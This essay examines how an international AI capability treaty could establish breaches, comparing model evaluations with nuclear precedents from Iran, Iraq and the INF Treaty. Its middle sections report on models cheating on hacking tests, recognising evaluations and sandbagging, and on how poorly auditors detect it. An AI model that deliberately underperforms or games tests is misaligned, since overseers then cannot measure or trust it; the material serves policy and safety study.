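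The agency could test Iran's explanation because Pakistan, the source of the parts, sent centrifuge components to Vienna in 2005. Laboratories compared the particles on them with those from Iran. That September, the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2005) reported that the results tended to support Iran's explanation for most of the highly enriched uranium. The agency still could not account for all the contamination, particularly the low-enriched uranium particles.

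Three weeks later the board found Iran in noncompliance anyway, by 22 votes to 1 with 12 abstentions. The IAEA resolution based the finding on Iran's "many failures and breaches" of its obligations, which the director general had set out in a report of November 2003. Iran had imported uranium, processed it and used some of it to test centrifuges without telling the agency, although its safeguards agreement required it to. Iran's explanation for the particles had largely held up, but the particles had given inspectors a reason to keep asking questions, and the answers exposed conduct that Iran could not blame on contaminated equipment.

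The 2005 case is the best precedent for using AI scores in this way. The board didn't need to settle where every particle came from. Likewise, if an inquiry had uncovered a secret training run, an AI inspectorate would not need to settle whether the model's true score was 56% or 49%. Inspectors might even have an equivalent of the Pakistani parts, because Article VII of the draft by Scher and colleagues lets them rerun computing jobs that a party has declared. If a party says that a modest, declared run produced its model, inspectors could repeat part of the run and see whether the results match.

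The board's second finding of noncompliance, on 12 June 2025, is a less comfortable precedent. Inspectors had found uranium particles at places that Iran had never declared as nuclear sites. IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), a report by the director general, concluded that Iran had given no technically credible explanation for signs of undeclared material and activities at three locations, Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Turquzabad. Iran had also not told the agency where the nuclear material and contaminated equipment had gone, according to a summary of the board's resolution. AFP's *UN nuclear watchdog slams Iran's 'non-compliance'* (2025) reported that the resolution passed by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions.

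The board based this finding on Iran's failure since 2019 to cooperate fully and promptly over undeclared material and activities at several sites, a ground that the IAEA (2026) board restated a year later. Failing to cooperate is conduct, but here it was closely tied to the measurements, because a state can fail to explain a particle only if the particle is really there. Relying on the measurements was reasonable in Iran's case, since a laboratory can check a particle's enrichment without Iran's help. An AI score is less reliable. If an inspectorate charged a party with failing to explain a surprising result that came from a faulty grading program, the party would have had no true explanation of its conduct to give, so the charge would depend on the score as much as a direct accusation would.

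An inspectorate could avoid this by distinguishing a refusal to provide records from an inability to explain a result. A party that won't hand over its training logs has broken a duty to provide them, whatever its model scored. If it hands over everything but can't explain why the model did so well, it hasn't broken that duty, and the inspectorate should test the model again.

The Iranian case also shows that an inquiry can be slow and can easily stall. More than two years passed between the discovery of the first particles and the 2005 finding, long enough for several generations of AI models. In June 2025, Israel and the United States attacked Iranian nuclear sites. *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* (Davenport, 2025) reports that the board passed another resolution that November urging Iran to implement safeguards fully, and that Iran responded by cancelling an agreement with the agency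 on resuming safeguards at the damaged sites. A state that withdraws access adds to the case against it, but inspectors also learn less about what it is doing.

### When the model already exists

An inquiry into conduct works best when the breach is an event, such as a training run. If an agreement bans a capability, there may be no such event to find. Suppose a party trained a model before the agreement took effect, declared it and opened its records. Two years later, testers discover a new way of prompting the model that enables it to take control of a power company's network. Nobody has lied or hidden anything. If the party is in breach, it is because it has the model, and the test is the only evidence.

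This could happen often. Scher and colleagues estimate that between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP already existed in mid-2025. Their draft restricts further training of such models but does not ban their use. They also consider it much easier to verify that nobody is creating a new model than that nobody is using an existing one for something dangerous. New models pose a similar problem because, as Daley warns in War on the Rocks, more efficient training methods could let a run within the computing limit produce a dangerous model.

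Supporters of the inquiry view can reply that negotiators should attach duties to a high score. One possible rule that Baker describes would require developers to stop training a model once its hacking ability reaches a set level on an objective benchmark. An agreement could extend this to finished models. If the inspectorate certified a score above the limit, the owner would have ten days to secure every copy, restrict access to the model and submit it for a second test. Car recalls work similarly. A regulator that discovers faulty brakes orders the maker to fix them, and a maker that ignores the order breaks the law even if it didn't know about the fault when it sold the cars.

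With such a duty, the inspectorate would again have conduct to investigate. It could check whether the owner had cut off users and accounted for the copies, and the owner would have a chance to comply before anyone accused it. But the order to withdraw the model would still rest on the score. A company told to withdraw its best model could lose a lot of money, and its government would contest a doubtful test almost as hard as it would contest a charge. So the inspectorate would need stronger evidence for an order than for a question, though perhaps not as strong as for a finding of breach.

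The duty also fails if the owner can't perform it. Many older models have open weights, so anyone can download the numbers that make the model work and run a private copy. If one of these models were found to have a forbidden ability, the developer's home government could order the developer to stop distributing it but could not recover the copies already in other countries.

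## The view that the accused must show compliance because a low score proves little

If only a high score can open an inquiry, a party can avoid one by making its models score low. A model can also score low without any deception, when testers don't find the prompt that would bring out its ability. People who worry most about these cases would reverse the burden of proof, so that once there is good reason to suspect a model, its owner must show that it is under the limit.

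Supporters of this view argue that if a model takes control of a replica of a power company's network, it plainly has the ability to do so, but it may have that ability even if it fails the test. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, therefore treats a capability test as a lower bound on what a model can do and never as an upper bound. It notes that even without deception, people often keep discovering a model's abilities for months after its release.

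A high score can mislead too, but testers can check it. AISI tested the hacking skill of five models from OpenAI and Anthropic by having them find a string of text hidden in a simulated environment. All five cheated in some runs, from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. A model that reaches the string by a forbidden shortcut hasn't shown the skill the task measures. Testers can look for such runs in the logs and discard them. The log of a failed attempt is less useful, because it rarely shows whether the model could have done better.

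Harack and colleagues argue that negative claims are generally hard to prove. A state can prove that it has nuclear weapons by detonating one, but no single demonstration can prove that it has none. Outsiders need a lot of evidence, of various kinds, to be confident in a negative claim. With AI, the accused state controls most of that evidence because it has the training logs, the data centres and the staff. Supporters of this view conclude that the party with the evidence should have to produce it.

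English courts put the burden on the accused in driving licence cases. The prosecutor doesn't have to prove that a man charged with driving without a licence has none, because a man who has one can easily produce it. But no document shows that a model lacks an ability, so a developer might be unable to clear itself even if it had complied. Whether the burden is fair therefore depends on whether an honest party could meet it.

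### What sixty failures show

The usual evidence that a model lacks an ability is a run of failures. Suppose a model makes n independent attempts at a task and fails every time. If its true success rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which that probability falls to 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n when n is large because ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

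If a model fails all 60 attempts at a task, testers can be 95% confident that its success rate is below about 5%. At a 5% success rate, an attacker who made 60 attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Testers could lower the bound to 0.1% by recording 3,000 failures without a success, but at that rate an attacker who made 1,000 attempts would still have a 63% chance of at least one success.

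Attempts are often less independent than the formula requires. Suppose the 60 failures came from ten attempts at each of six tasks, and a model that fails a task once nearly always fails it again. The testers have then learned little more than they would from six independent failures, for which the bound is 39%.

The formula also bounds only the success rate under test conditions. Suppose the model performs at full strength in a fraction q of the attempts and deliberately fails the rest. If p is its success rate at full strength, its success rate in the test is q × p. Sixty failures show that q × p is probably below 5%, so p could be as high as 5% divided by q. If q is one half, the bound on p doubles to 10%. If q is one in twenty, the bound rises to 100%, and the test has ruled out nothing. Testers don't know q, and a developer who set out to deceive them may have reduced it to zero, in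 which case further failures would add no evidence about p.

Weak elicitation can produce a false negative without any bad faith. In mid-2026 AISI reported that raising the limit on how much computing power an agent may use in a test changes its measured capability and the difficulty of the tasks it can solve. If a model fails sixty times with an hour of computing per attempt, those failures put a bound on what it can do in an hour, but not on what it could do in a day.

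### Models that recognise a test

To sandbag without its developer's help, a model would have to tell tests from real use. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured how well 12 models can do this. They collected 413 records of tests and 333 of real use, and asked each model which kind it was reading. Their main measure is the probability that a model rates a random test record as more test-like than a random record of real use, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than the same company's older ones.

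Even this measurement depends on elicitation. Questions that brought out one model's ability to recognise tests could leave another model scoring close to chance, so Li and colleagues chose separate questions for each model. The resulting scores may still understate the models' ability.

Some models also write unprompted comments about the test in their reasoning before they answer. Li and colleagues cite an Anthropic report in which the rate of such comments rose from 20% to 80% over the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported a rise from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental training run. The two reports used different tests, so their levels aren't comparable, but both rates rose steeply during training.

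*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside organisation declined to assess whether a leading model was misaligned (prone to behaviour its developers don't want), because the model remarked on the tests so often that the results were unreliable. An inspectorate with similarly unreliable results could not clear a model, but under the usual burden of proof it could not accuse the owner either, so the owner would benefit from the doubt.

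Models are getting better at recognising tests, a skill that sandbagging requires, but this is weak evidence that they sandbag. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they remarked on the test. It also cites Nayan and colleagues, who found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. The evaluator that withheld judgement was assessing how a model behaves, whereas a capability limit concerns what it can do. A model that behaves better when it recognises a test may still do its best on a hacking task.

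### How well auditors catch sandbagging

AISI and its partners have tested whether auditors can catch sandbagging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes a contest between two small teams. One team prepared five models, two that underperformed on purpose and three that were honest. The other team had to tell them apart without knowing how the first team had made them. The honest models could have odd behaviors, such as switching languages, that might look suspicious but did not affect their scores.

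In the first phase, the auditors had 160 person-hours and classified one of the five models correctly. They missed one of the two sandbagging models and wrongly flagged all three honest ones. In the second phase, they had another 80 person-hours and could train the models further. They found the sandbagging model they had missed, but still classified only two of the five correctly, slightly fewer than coin tosses would get on average.

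In AISI's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*, Taylor and colleagues evaluated ten detection methods. They warn that ten models (five in an easier trial game and five in the main one) and one team of auditors are too few to estimate a general detection rate. The models also came from a team trying to defeat the auditors, so they may have been harder to catch than models that sandbag by accident. That makes them a reasonable stand-in for the models of a state that cheats, but a poor one for those of an ordinary developer.

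More recently, *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) tested a statistical method that flags unusual patterns of answers, with the threshold set to wrongly flag 10% of genuine models. Over three variants of the experiment, the method caught 28 of 31 runs in which a model underperformed selectively, but only 11 of 31 in which the model underperformed uniformly. In the simplest variant, it caught 2 of 11 uniform runs, not much higher than its false-alarm rate. The experiment used a safety benchmark, so the rates could differ in tests of hacking or biology.

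Missed sandbagging supports the claim that a low score proves little. But the false alarms count against putting the burden of proof on the accused, because they show how easily an honest model can be suspected. If an inspectorate had relied on the auditors' verdicts in the first phase, the owners of three honest models would have had to prove their innocence, and the owner of one sandbagging model would have been cleared.

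Taylor and colleagues were more successful at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. A little further training on the test task restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. A low score after such training is much stronger evidence that a model lacks an ability than a low score before it, though Taylor and colleagues caution that their models may have been easier to restore than real ones. Some models that weren't sandbagging also improved, so a higher score doesn't prove that anyone cheated, and the owner could again object that the testers had trained the ability into the model. This method also requires the owner to let testers train a copy of the model, so a party that wanted a convincing clean result would have to give them far more access than an ordinary customer has.

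### What a party could offer in its defence

A party that had to prove compliance could submit a safety case, which Brundage and colleagues describe as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe. The operator of an oil platform in British waters has to submit one before production starts. The regulator can withhold acceptance until the operator has answered its objections, and doesn't have to prove that the platform is dangerous.

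If the limit were 50%, the party's main claim would be that it has no model that completes more than half of the defined tasks. It would have to show that its declared models scored well below 50%, that the testers made a serious effort to bring out the models' abilities, that nobody had made the models stronger since the test, and that it had no undeclared models. The inspectorate could then say which of these claims it doubted and what evidence would satisfy it. Brundage and colleagues expect auditors at the second of their four assurance levels to check most or all of a safety case, and auditors at the third level to verify every important part directly.

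They also point out that a good result for one model can be misleading, because a developer usually has many models, including intermediate versions, internal research models and variants for particular customers. An accurate audit of its best-known product can still miss its most dangerous model. A declared model may also become more dangerous when its owner connects it to a new tool. Brundage and colleagues would have an audit's conclusions lapse automatically when something important changes, so a party would have to keep renewing its proof.

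A party trying to show that it has no undeclared models can account for its computing power. Harack and colleagues point out that the more of a limited supply a party can account for, the smaller any hidden activity can be. If a party owns 100,000 chips and can show what 98,000 of them were doing, a secret training run can have used at most 2,000, plus any chips the inspectorate doesn't know about. Combining independent checks also makes evasion harder. In an example by Harack and colleagues, a cheating party with a 20% chance of evading one check and a 5% chance of evading another has a 1% chance of evading both. But a government that both runs the data centre and employs its staff might defeat the two checks by the same means, which could raise its chance of evading both to as much as 5%.

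A dishonest party might still hide an ability in a declared model. Harack and colleagues doubt that even skilled inspectors with full access could catch this, unless they had the time and resources to test the party's training method extensively on other data. They mention the alternative of capping the size of models somewhat below the smallest that could pose a serious threat. Without such a cap, a treaty that required certainty would put every party in breach, including the accuser. Negotiators who put the burden on the accused would therefore also have to decide how much evidence would meet it.

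### When a party refuses access

Brundage and colleagues propose that when a company refuses access without good reason, auditors should draw an adverse inference, namely that the missing evidence would have counted against the company. An arbitrator would settle disagreements between the auditors and the company.

Brundage and colleagues cite two accounting standards as precedents, but one of them, *AS 3105* (2017), is milder than their proposal. It comes from the PCAOB, the board that oversees the auditors of listed American companies. If a client significantly restricts an audit, the auditor should ordinarily disclaim an opinion, which means stating that she can't tell whether the accounts are fair. An adverse opinion, which states that the accounts are not fair, requires her to conclude that they depart from accounting rules, so the client's restriction alone doesn't justify one.

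Like an auditor, an AI inspectorate could report that it was unable to determine whether a party had complied. Few listed companies could tolerate such a report for long, because investors rely on audited accounts, but a government hiding a breach might welcome one. A treaty could penalize a refusal to allow testing, for example by barring the party from using the model until testers had examined it. This would give the party a reason to cooperate without requiring the inspectorate to claim that it had found a breach.

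Compliant parties may also have good reasons to refuse a test. Harack and colleagues give the example of a secret test that checks whether a party's model can recognise a particular camouflage pattern. The result could expose a weakness in the party's armed forces, whether or not the model was within the limit.

The more often compliant parties would refuse an inspection, the less a refusal proves. If nine in ten violators and six in ten compliant parties would refuse, a refusal multiplies the odds of a breach by only 1.5. If the inspection protected secrets so well that only one in ten compliant parties would refuse, while the rate among violators stayed the same, a refusal would multiply the odds by nine. An inspectorate that wants to draw adverse inferences from refusals therefore has to offer access that a compliant party could accept.

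### Iraq's missing weapons

Iraq is the best-known example of a state that had to prove it had no banned weapons. After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council ordered it to declare its chemical and biological weapons and destroy them under international supervision. Iraq denied until 1995 that it had made biological weapons, and the inspectors' early failure to find them was a false negative. The inspectors left Iraq in 1998.

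The Council tried again on 8 November 2002, when it unanimously passed Resolution 1441. The resolution stated that Iraq was already in material breach of its obligations and gave it a final opportunity to comply. Iraq had 30 days to submit a "currently accurate, full, and complete declaration" of its weapons programmes, and had to give inspectors immediate and unrestricted access. False statements or omissions in the declaration, together with a failure to cooperate, would be a further material breach.

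Iraq handed over a declaration of about 12,000 pages on 7 December 2002, but it left old questions open. In January 2003 Hans Blix, who led the UN's chemical and biological weapons inspectors, told the UN Security Council that an Iraqi air force document indicated that Iraq had dropped 13,000 chemical bombs between 1983 and 1988. Iraq had declared using 19,500. The other 6,500 bombs would have held about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent. Iraq also said it had destroyed its anthrax in 1991, but had little convincing evidence of this.

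The American government treated these gaps as signs of guilt. On 5 February Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, told the Council that Iraq had not verifiably accounted for even a teaspoonful of its anthrax. By 14 February Blix's teams had carried out more than 400 inspections and found no banned chemical or biological weapons except a small number of empty chemical munitions. Blix was more careful about the missing tonnes of chemical agent, saying "One must not jump to the conclusion that they exist", though he didn't rule out that they did. The United States and its allies invaded on 20 March.

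The American-led Iraq Survey Group then searched the country and reported in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991. It found a small number of old chemical munitions but no credible sign that Iraq had resumed production. The group also concluded that Saddam Hussein had wanted to be able to rebuild his weapons programmes once sanctions ended. His intentions may have justified suspicion, but the stockpiles his government had failed to account for no longer existed.

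Saddam's obstruction was also weaker evidence than it seemed. Harack and colleagues recall that he had obstructed an earlier UN inspection body because he feared it would reveal how his security services worked and foreign powers would use that information to attack his regime. He therefore had a reason to keep inspectors out whether or not he had weapons.

An AI developer could easily end up in a similar position. Suppose a company trained a powerful model, deleted it before an agreement took effect and kept few records. If a rival government later claimed that the model still existed, the company could not prove that nobody had kept a copy. Deleting a file can leave no trace, whereas destroying tonnes of chemical agent may at least leave residue in the soil for inspectors to sample.

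### Duties that apply before any suspicion

Supporters of this view can reply that the burden is much fairer if every party accepts the same disclosure duties in advance. The START treaty of 1991, which limited American and Soviet nuclear arsenals, required each side to broadcast data from its missile test flights so that the other could receive it. A side that withheld the data would have broken a clear rule, regardless of what the missile could do. Because both sides had the same duty, neither could complain that its rival had invented the demand to embarrass it.

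An AI agreement could likewise require each party to register its large models, keep the training logs and store a sealed copy of every model. An outside witness could watch when a party deleted one. Harack and colleagues favour agreements built on declarations, because an accuser then only has to find a discrepancy between a declaration and the facts. Parties could submit sensitive information encrypted at the start and reveal parts when challenged. Harack and colleagues acknowledge that a false entry might then go unnoticed until someone opened it.

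Iraq also had duties in advance, since the Council had ordered it in 1991 to destroy its weapons under supervision. It destroyed many of them in secret instead, and by 2002 it could not recreate the evidence. So an agreement also needs a way for a party to make up for missing records. For example, a party that lost its training logs in a fire could report the loss and let testers train and examine a copy of the model.

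## The view that finding a breach is a political judgment

Fixed protocols, inspections and disclosure duties would give an inspectorate better evidence. People who take the most sceptical view can welcome that and still doubt that it would settle one state's accusation against another. Governments would still decide how much doubt to accept before they call something a breach, and how to respond.

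Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, made the argument about consequences in his 1961 essay "After Detection—What?". The main arms control proposal then was a ban on nuclear tests, and the debate was mostly about how to detect secret explosions. *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) quotes his warning that a government will cheat even when detection is almost certain if it thinks it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction".

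Iklé doubted that most of the possible reactions to a violation would work. He thought world opinion would do little because people forget quickly. The injured country might not want to endanger more promising policies over a violation that had already succeeded. If it only resumed its own tests, the cheater would be no worse off than without a treaty, and would have gained if nobody had noticed. Iklé thought that only the threat of a military build-up that went beyond resuming tests would deter a determined violator. But the accuser would have to pay for the build-up and risk a faster arms race. Iklé (1960) had already studied the same problem in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, written for RAND, an American research institute.

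Forty years later, Roberts found some of this too gloomy. The United States had joined more than 30 arms control measures, many with their own bodies for handling complaints, and an American negotiator said sanctions had helped change North Korea's decisions in its nuclear crisis. But countries not threatened by a violation still had little reason to act. Middle Eastern governments showed little interest in North Korea's breach, and East Asian governments showed little interest in Iraq's.

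Roberts also found that many allies distrusted American evidence. In the 1980s the Reagan administration failed to persuade them of its "Yellow Rain" charge, which accused Moscow and its allies of attacking people with poisons in breach of arms control agreements. He added that other governments must find it more convenient to argue about evidence than to join in punishing a violator. If an inspectorate reported that a model scored 56% against a limit of 50%, a government that depended on trade with the accused party could ask for more tasks, and then for a different grader if the score held up.

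### Three inspections or seven

In the 1963 talks on a nuclear test ban, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year, and Washington asked for seven. Inspectors would have to visit some sites because seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, but inspections also gave the other side a chance to spy. Daley argues in War on the Rocks that both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty to accept, and that neither came from a technical expert.

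Technical experts could have calculated the chance of finding a secret test with each number of visits. Suppose, for illustration, that seismographs left 50 suspicious tremors a year and one was a bomb. Inspectors who chose sites at random would find it 6% of the time with three visits and 14% with seven. If ten of the tremors were bombs, they would find at least one about 50% of the time with three visits and 81% with seven. The calculation doesn't show which chance is good enough, because that depends on how much one secret test would matter and how much a government minds foreign inspectors.

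The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty language, so the gap between three and seven was not the only obstacle. The treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests. Seismology improved, but American experts still argued for years about whether Soviet tests had exceeded an agreed size.

In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda (2026) and co-writer James McKeon, both nuclear specialists, draw lessons from this history for AI. They accept that missing technology has limited verification, but they think the main obstacles have been political, at home as well as abroad, and expect the same with AI. They advise against planning around the worst case, because a government that imagines a catastrophe behind every gap in the evidence will find no amount of doubt tolerable. They still recommend doing technical work before a political opening appears, defining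 terms carefully and setting up an exchange between verification experts.

### The dispute over Russia's 9M729 missile

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and it defined range carefully. For a cruise missile, range meant the greatest distance it could fly in its standard design mode before it ran out of fuel. The negotiators had therefore settled how hard to push a system when measuring what it can do, and elicitation raises a similar question for AI.

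The treaty also had unusually strong verification. In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues scored 31 arms control agreements on features such as inspectors' access, and the INF Treaty came third with 53.7 out of 100. But its on-site inspections ended in 2001 under the treaty's terms, so no inspectors were in place when the dispute began.

In July 2014 the US State Department publicly charged Russia with testing a banned cruise missile. It did not name the missile or reveal when, where or how far it had flown. American officials said they had told Russia more in private, but they held back details that might expose their intelligence sources. Russia called the charge baseless and complained that it could not tell which missile the Americans meant. An American official publicly identified it as the 9M729 only in late 2017, months after a US general had told Congress that Russia was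 deploying it. Russia then acknowledged that the missile existed but insisted its range was lawful.

Dan Coats, the US director of national intelligence, gave a fuller account in November 2018. The treaty let each side test missiles meant for ships or aircraft from a fixed launcher on land, even over long distances. According to Coats, Russia first tested the 9M729 from a fixed launcher to distances well beyond 500 kilometres, then tested the same missile from a mobile launcher to distances under 500 kilometres. Each series of tests could look lawful on its own, but together they gave Russia a mobile ground-launched missile with a banned range. Coats did not publish the flight data, so the public had to take his word for the distances.

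In January 2019 Russia showed journalists and foreign officers the missile's launch container and said the missile had a maximum range of 480 kilometres. American officials dismissed the display because nobody can tell a missile's range by looking at its container.

Russia also charged that American missile defence launchers in Romania could fire Tomahawk cruise missiles, that some target missiles used in American tests were banned missiles, and that armed drones fitted the treaty's definition of a cruise missile. The United States rejected all three charges.

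Both sides could take their complaints to the Special Verification Commission, which the treaty had created for such disputes. It met in 2016, for the first time in 13 years, and again in 2017. But it could act only if its members agreed, and they included both the accuser and the accused. It had no independent judge to rule on the range.

NATO allies accepted the American charge only gradually. In July 2018 they said only that a Russian violation was the most plausible assessment, given that Russia had offered no credible answer. In December they declared that Russia was in violation. By then they had seen more American intelligence, and the Dutch government said it had confirmed the violation from its own intelligence. But President Trump had also announced in October that the United States would leave the treaty, which gave allies a strong reason to appear united, so the evidence may not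 fully explain the change.

The United States suspended its obligations in February 2019, and Russia did the same. The treaty ended on 2 August. Sixteen days later the United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile to a range of more than 500 kilometres, using a launcher from the same family as those in Romania. The outcome fits Iklé's warning well, because the American response freed Russia from the rule it was accused of breaking, and the 9M729 remained in service.

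### What more evidence could have changed

More evidence could have narrowed the dispute about range. If the United States had shared flight records in 2014, its allies might have backed the charge years earlier. If Russia had let inspectors measure the missile's fuel tank and engine, they could have estimated whether it could fly much farther than 480 kilometres. But each side would have had to reveal secrets, and neither trusted the other enough to do that.

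Evidence about the 9M729 could not have resolved Russia's complaint about the launchers in Romania. That complaint depended partly on whether a launcher breaks the treaty if it could fire a banned missile, or only if someone has tested it with one. Flight data also could not have made the treaty more attractive to governments that were losing interest in it. Both Washington and Moscow had complained that the treaty bound them while China freely built the same kinds of missile.

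Some accusers are also impatient with proof. Wallop, a Republican senator who had advised on earlier nuclear talks, dismissed much of the debate over Soviet violations as quibbling over "technical and legalistic trivia". He thought the real issue was the state of America's armed forces after two decades of arms control. A more accurate measurement would not have changed his mind, or that of someone who wanted to keep a treaty despite small breaches.

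### American tests of Chinese models

The nearest AI equivalent is a series of reports on Chinese models by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate leading Chinese models. None of these reports is a noncompliance charge, because China has not accepted any limit on its models' capabilities.

| Published | Chinese models | Main US comparison models | Main finding on capability |
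|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss, Opus 4 | Behind the best US models on almost every benchmark |
| December 2025 | Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking | GPT-5, Opus 4, gpt-oss | The most capable Chinese model at its release, but behind leading US models |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini, Opus 4.6 | About eight months behind the frontier |
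| July 2026 | Z.ai's GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 | "Probably" the most capable open-weight model at its release |
| July 2026, with Britain's AISI | Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 | The "most cyber-capable" US models | "Significantly below" them in preliminary hacking tests |

CAISI published the first report with an openly political statement by Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, who said that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". The report also counted how often models repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives. CAISI ran a similar test on Kimi K2 Thinking and found much more censorship in Chinese than in English.

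Later reports are more cautious and include results that favour the Chinese developer. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that none of the publicly available attacks tested could hijack the model. The evaluators used Z.ai's own prompt for the mathematics tests, and scores were 5–10% lower without it.

Even careful testers must choose their benchmarks, and the choice can change the conclusion. DeepSeek's own figures put V4 Pro about level with American models released two months earlier, while CAISI (2026) put it level with GPT-5, released eight months earlier. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's result on one science benchmark, so DeepSeek had not simply invented its numbers. The difference came mainly from tests that DeepSeek had not reported, including a private software test. CAISI committed to its benchmarks in advance, which is a good defence against cherry-picking, but Chinese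 officials had no part in choosing them.

The comparison for Kimi K3 is open to more objections. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that K3 reached step 17 of a 32-step simulated attack on average, against 28.5 for the strongest American models. The testers had switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability. The estimate of K3's overall hacking ability came from a single benchmark of 41 tasks, on which K3 scored 32.2% and top American models averaged 76.2%. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, described those American models as unnamed.

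The developers had made larger claims when they released the models. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding between two recent versions of Anthropic's Opus, but the model scored well below an older version of Opus on CAISI's private software test. Moonshot claimed that K3 was comparable to the best American models. Chris McGuire contrasted that claim with the joint assessment in his contribution to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026).

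A capability limit would probably reverse these positions, even if the models stayed the same, because each government would have a reason to prefer the other side's numbers. Developers now gain customers by claiming high scores, and American officials like to report that Chinese models lag. If a high score were a breach, Beijing could cite CAISI's low figures in its defence, and Washington could quote Moonshot's advertising.

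Chinese officials' public answers in July and September were about a different American accusation, that Chinese companies had copied abilities from American models by distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. On 23 July, the day the K3 assessment appeared, a foreign ministry spokesman responded to a White House official's claim that Moonshot had distilled an Anthropic model. Gokce (2026), in *China says AI progress driven by 'self-reliance'*, reports that the spokesman attributed China's progress to its own efforts and objected to "politicizing" technology.

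The accusation grew more formal on 8 September, when three American security agencies named six Chinese companies. The National Law Review's *China's Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of "Industrial-Scale" AI Distillation* (2026) reports that the ministry called the charge baseless and said distillation was a normal practice that American companies also used. Another spokesperson said she had not read the specific reports but hoped Washington would refrain from "unfounded accusations", according to Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China, says FM* (2026). Because she had not read the reports, better evidence in them could not have changed her answer.

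Outside researchers disagree more about what the scores mean than about the scores themselves. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggested that distillation might explain K3's weakness at hacking. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, called the American lead "narrow and fragile" in The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, noted that evaluations had consistently put Chinese models behind for a year while Americans kept describing China as catching up or winning. On a visit to Washington, Qian asked how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer.

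A government also decides which results to publish. Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, complained in an August letter to the Commerce Department that CAISI no longer published results on how Chinese models manipulate their outputs. The GLM-5.2 report covers capabilities, security and safeguards but has no section on censorship. There may be an innocent reason, but a state accused of a breach would want to see the tests that its accuser had left out.

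### What agreed findings can still do

Defenders of measurement can accept much of this and still argue that evidence limits what a government can deny. Once the United States had named the 9M729, Russia could no longer claim not to know which missile was meant, and by 2019 it was defending a specific range of 480 kilometres. That didn't save the treaty, but it left a much smaller factual dispute, which other governments could judge more easily.

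The same treaty had settled an earlier problem with a measurement. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* (2026) recounts that the banned Soviet SS-20 and the permitted SS-25 had an identical first stage, so inspectors used neutron readings to tell the missiles apart. Because both sides had accepted the method, neither could easily dismiss an unwelcome reading as the other's invention. *If you can't trust then verify* makes a similar point about the American inspectors who spent two decades outside a Russian missile factory, X-raying containers large enough to hold a banned missile. On this account, verification kept the agreement working because the two governments did not trust each other.

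Wan and colleagues suggest a limit to this reply. They found that strong verification tended to come from political symmetry, in which both sides had the incentive and the ability to demand verification. Agreed measurements therefore result partly from good political conditions, and negotiators can't count on the measurements to create those conditions.

Findings that two laboratories agree on may matter most to governments that have not yet taken a side. Close allies of the accused will probably reject any score, and the accuser's allies may not need much evidence. But such findings could persuade a state that wants to keep the agreement and is unsure of the facts. AISI's tests put GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind the frontier in hacking, and CAISI found it similar to a model released four months earlier. The match makes the result harder to dismiss as American propaganda, though the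 Chinese government would give it more weight if one of the laboratories were Chinese.

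## Whether a second laboratory would get the same result

In September 1981 Alexander Haig, the US secretary of state, accused the Soviet Union of supplying fungal poisons to its allies fighting resistance forces in Laos and Cambodia. If he was right, Moscow was violating both the Geneva Protocol of 1925 and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, according to Tucker (2001), in *The "Yellow Rain" Controversy*. The US allies who doubted this "yellow rain" charge in the 1980s had their own laboratories.

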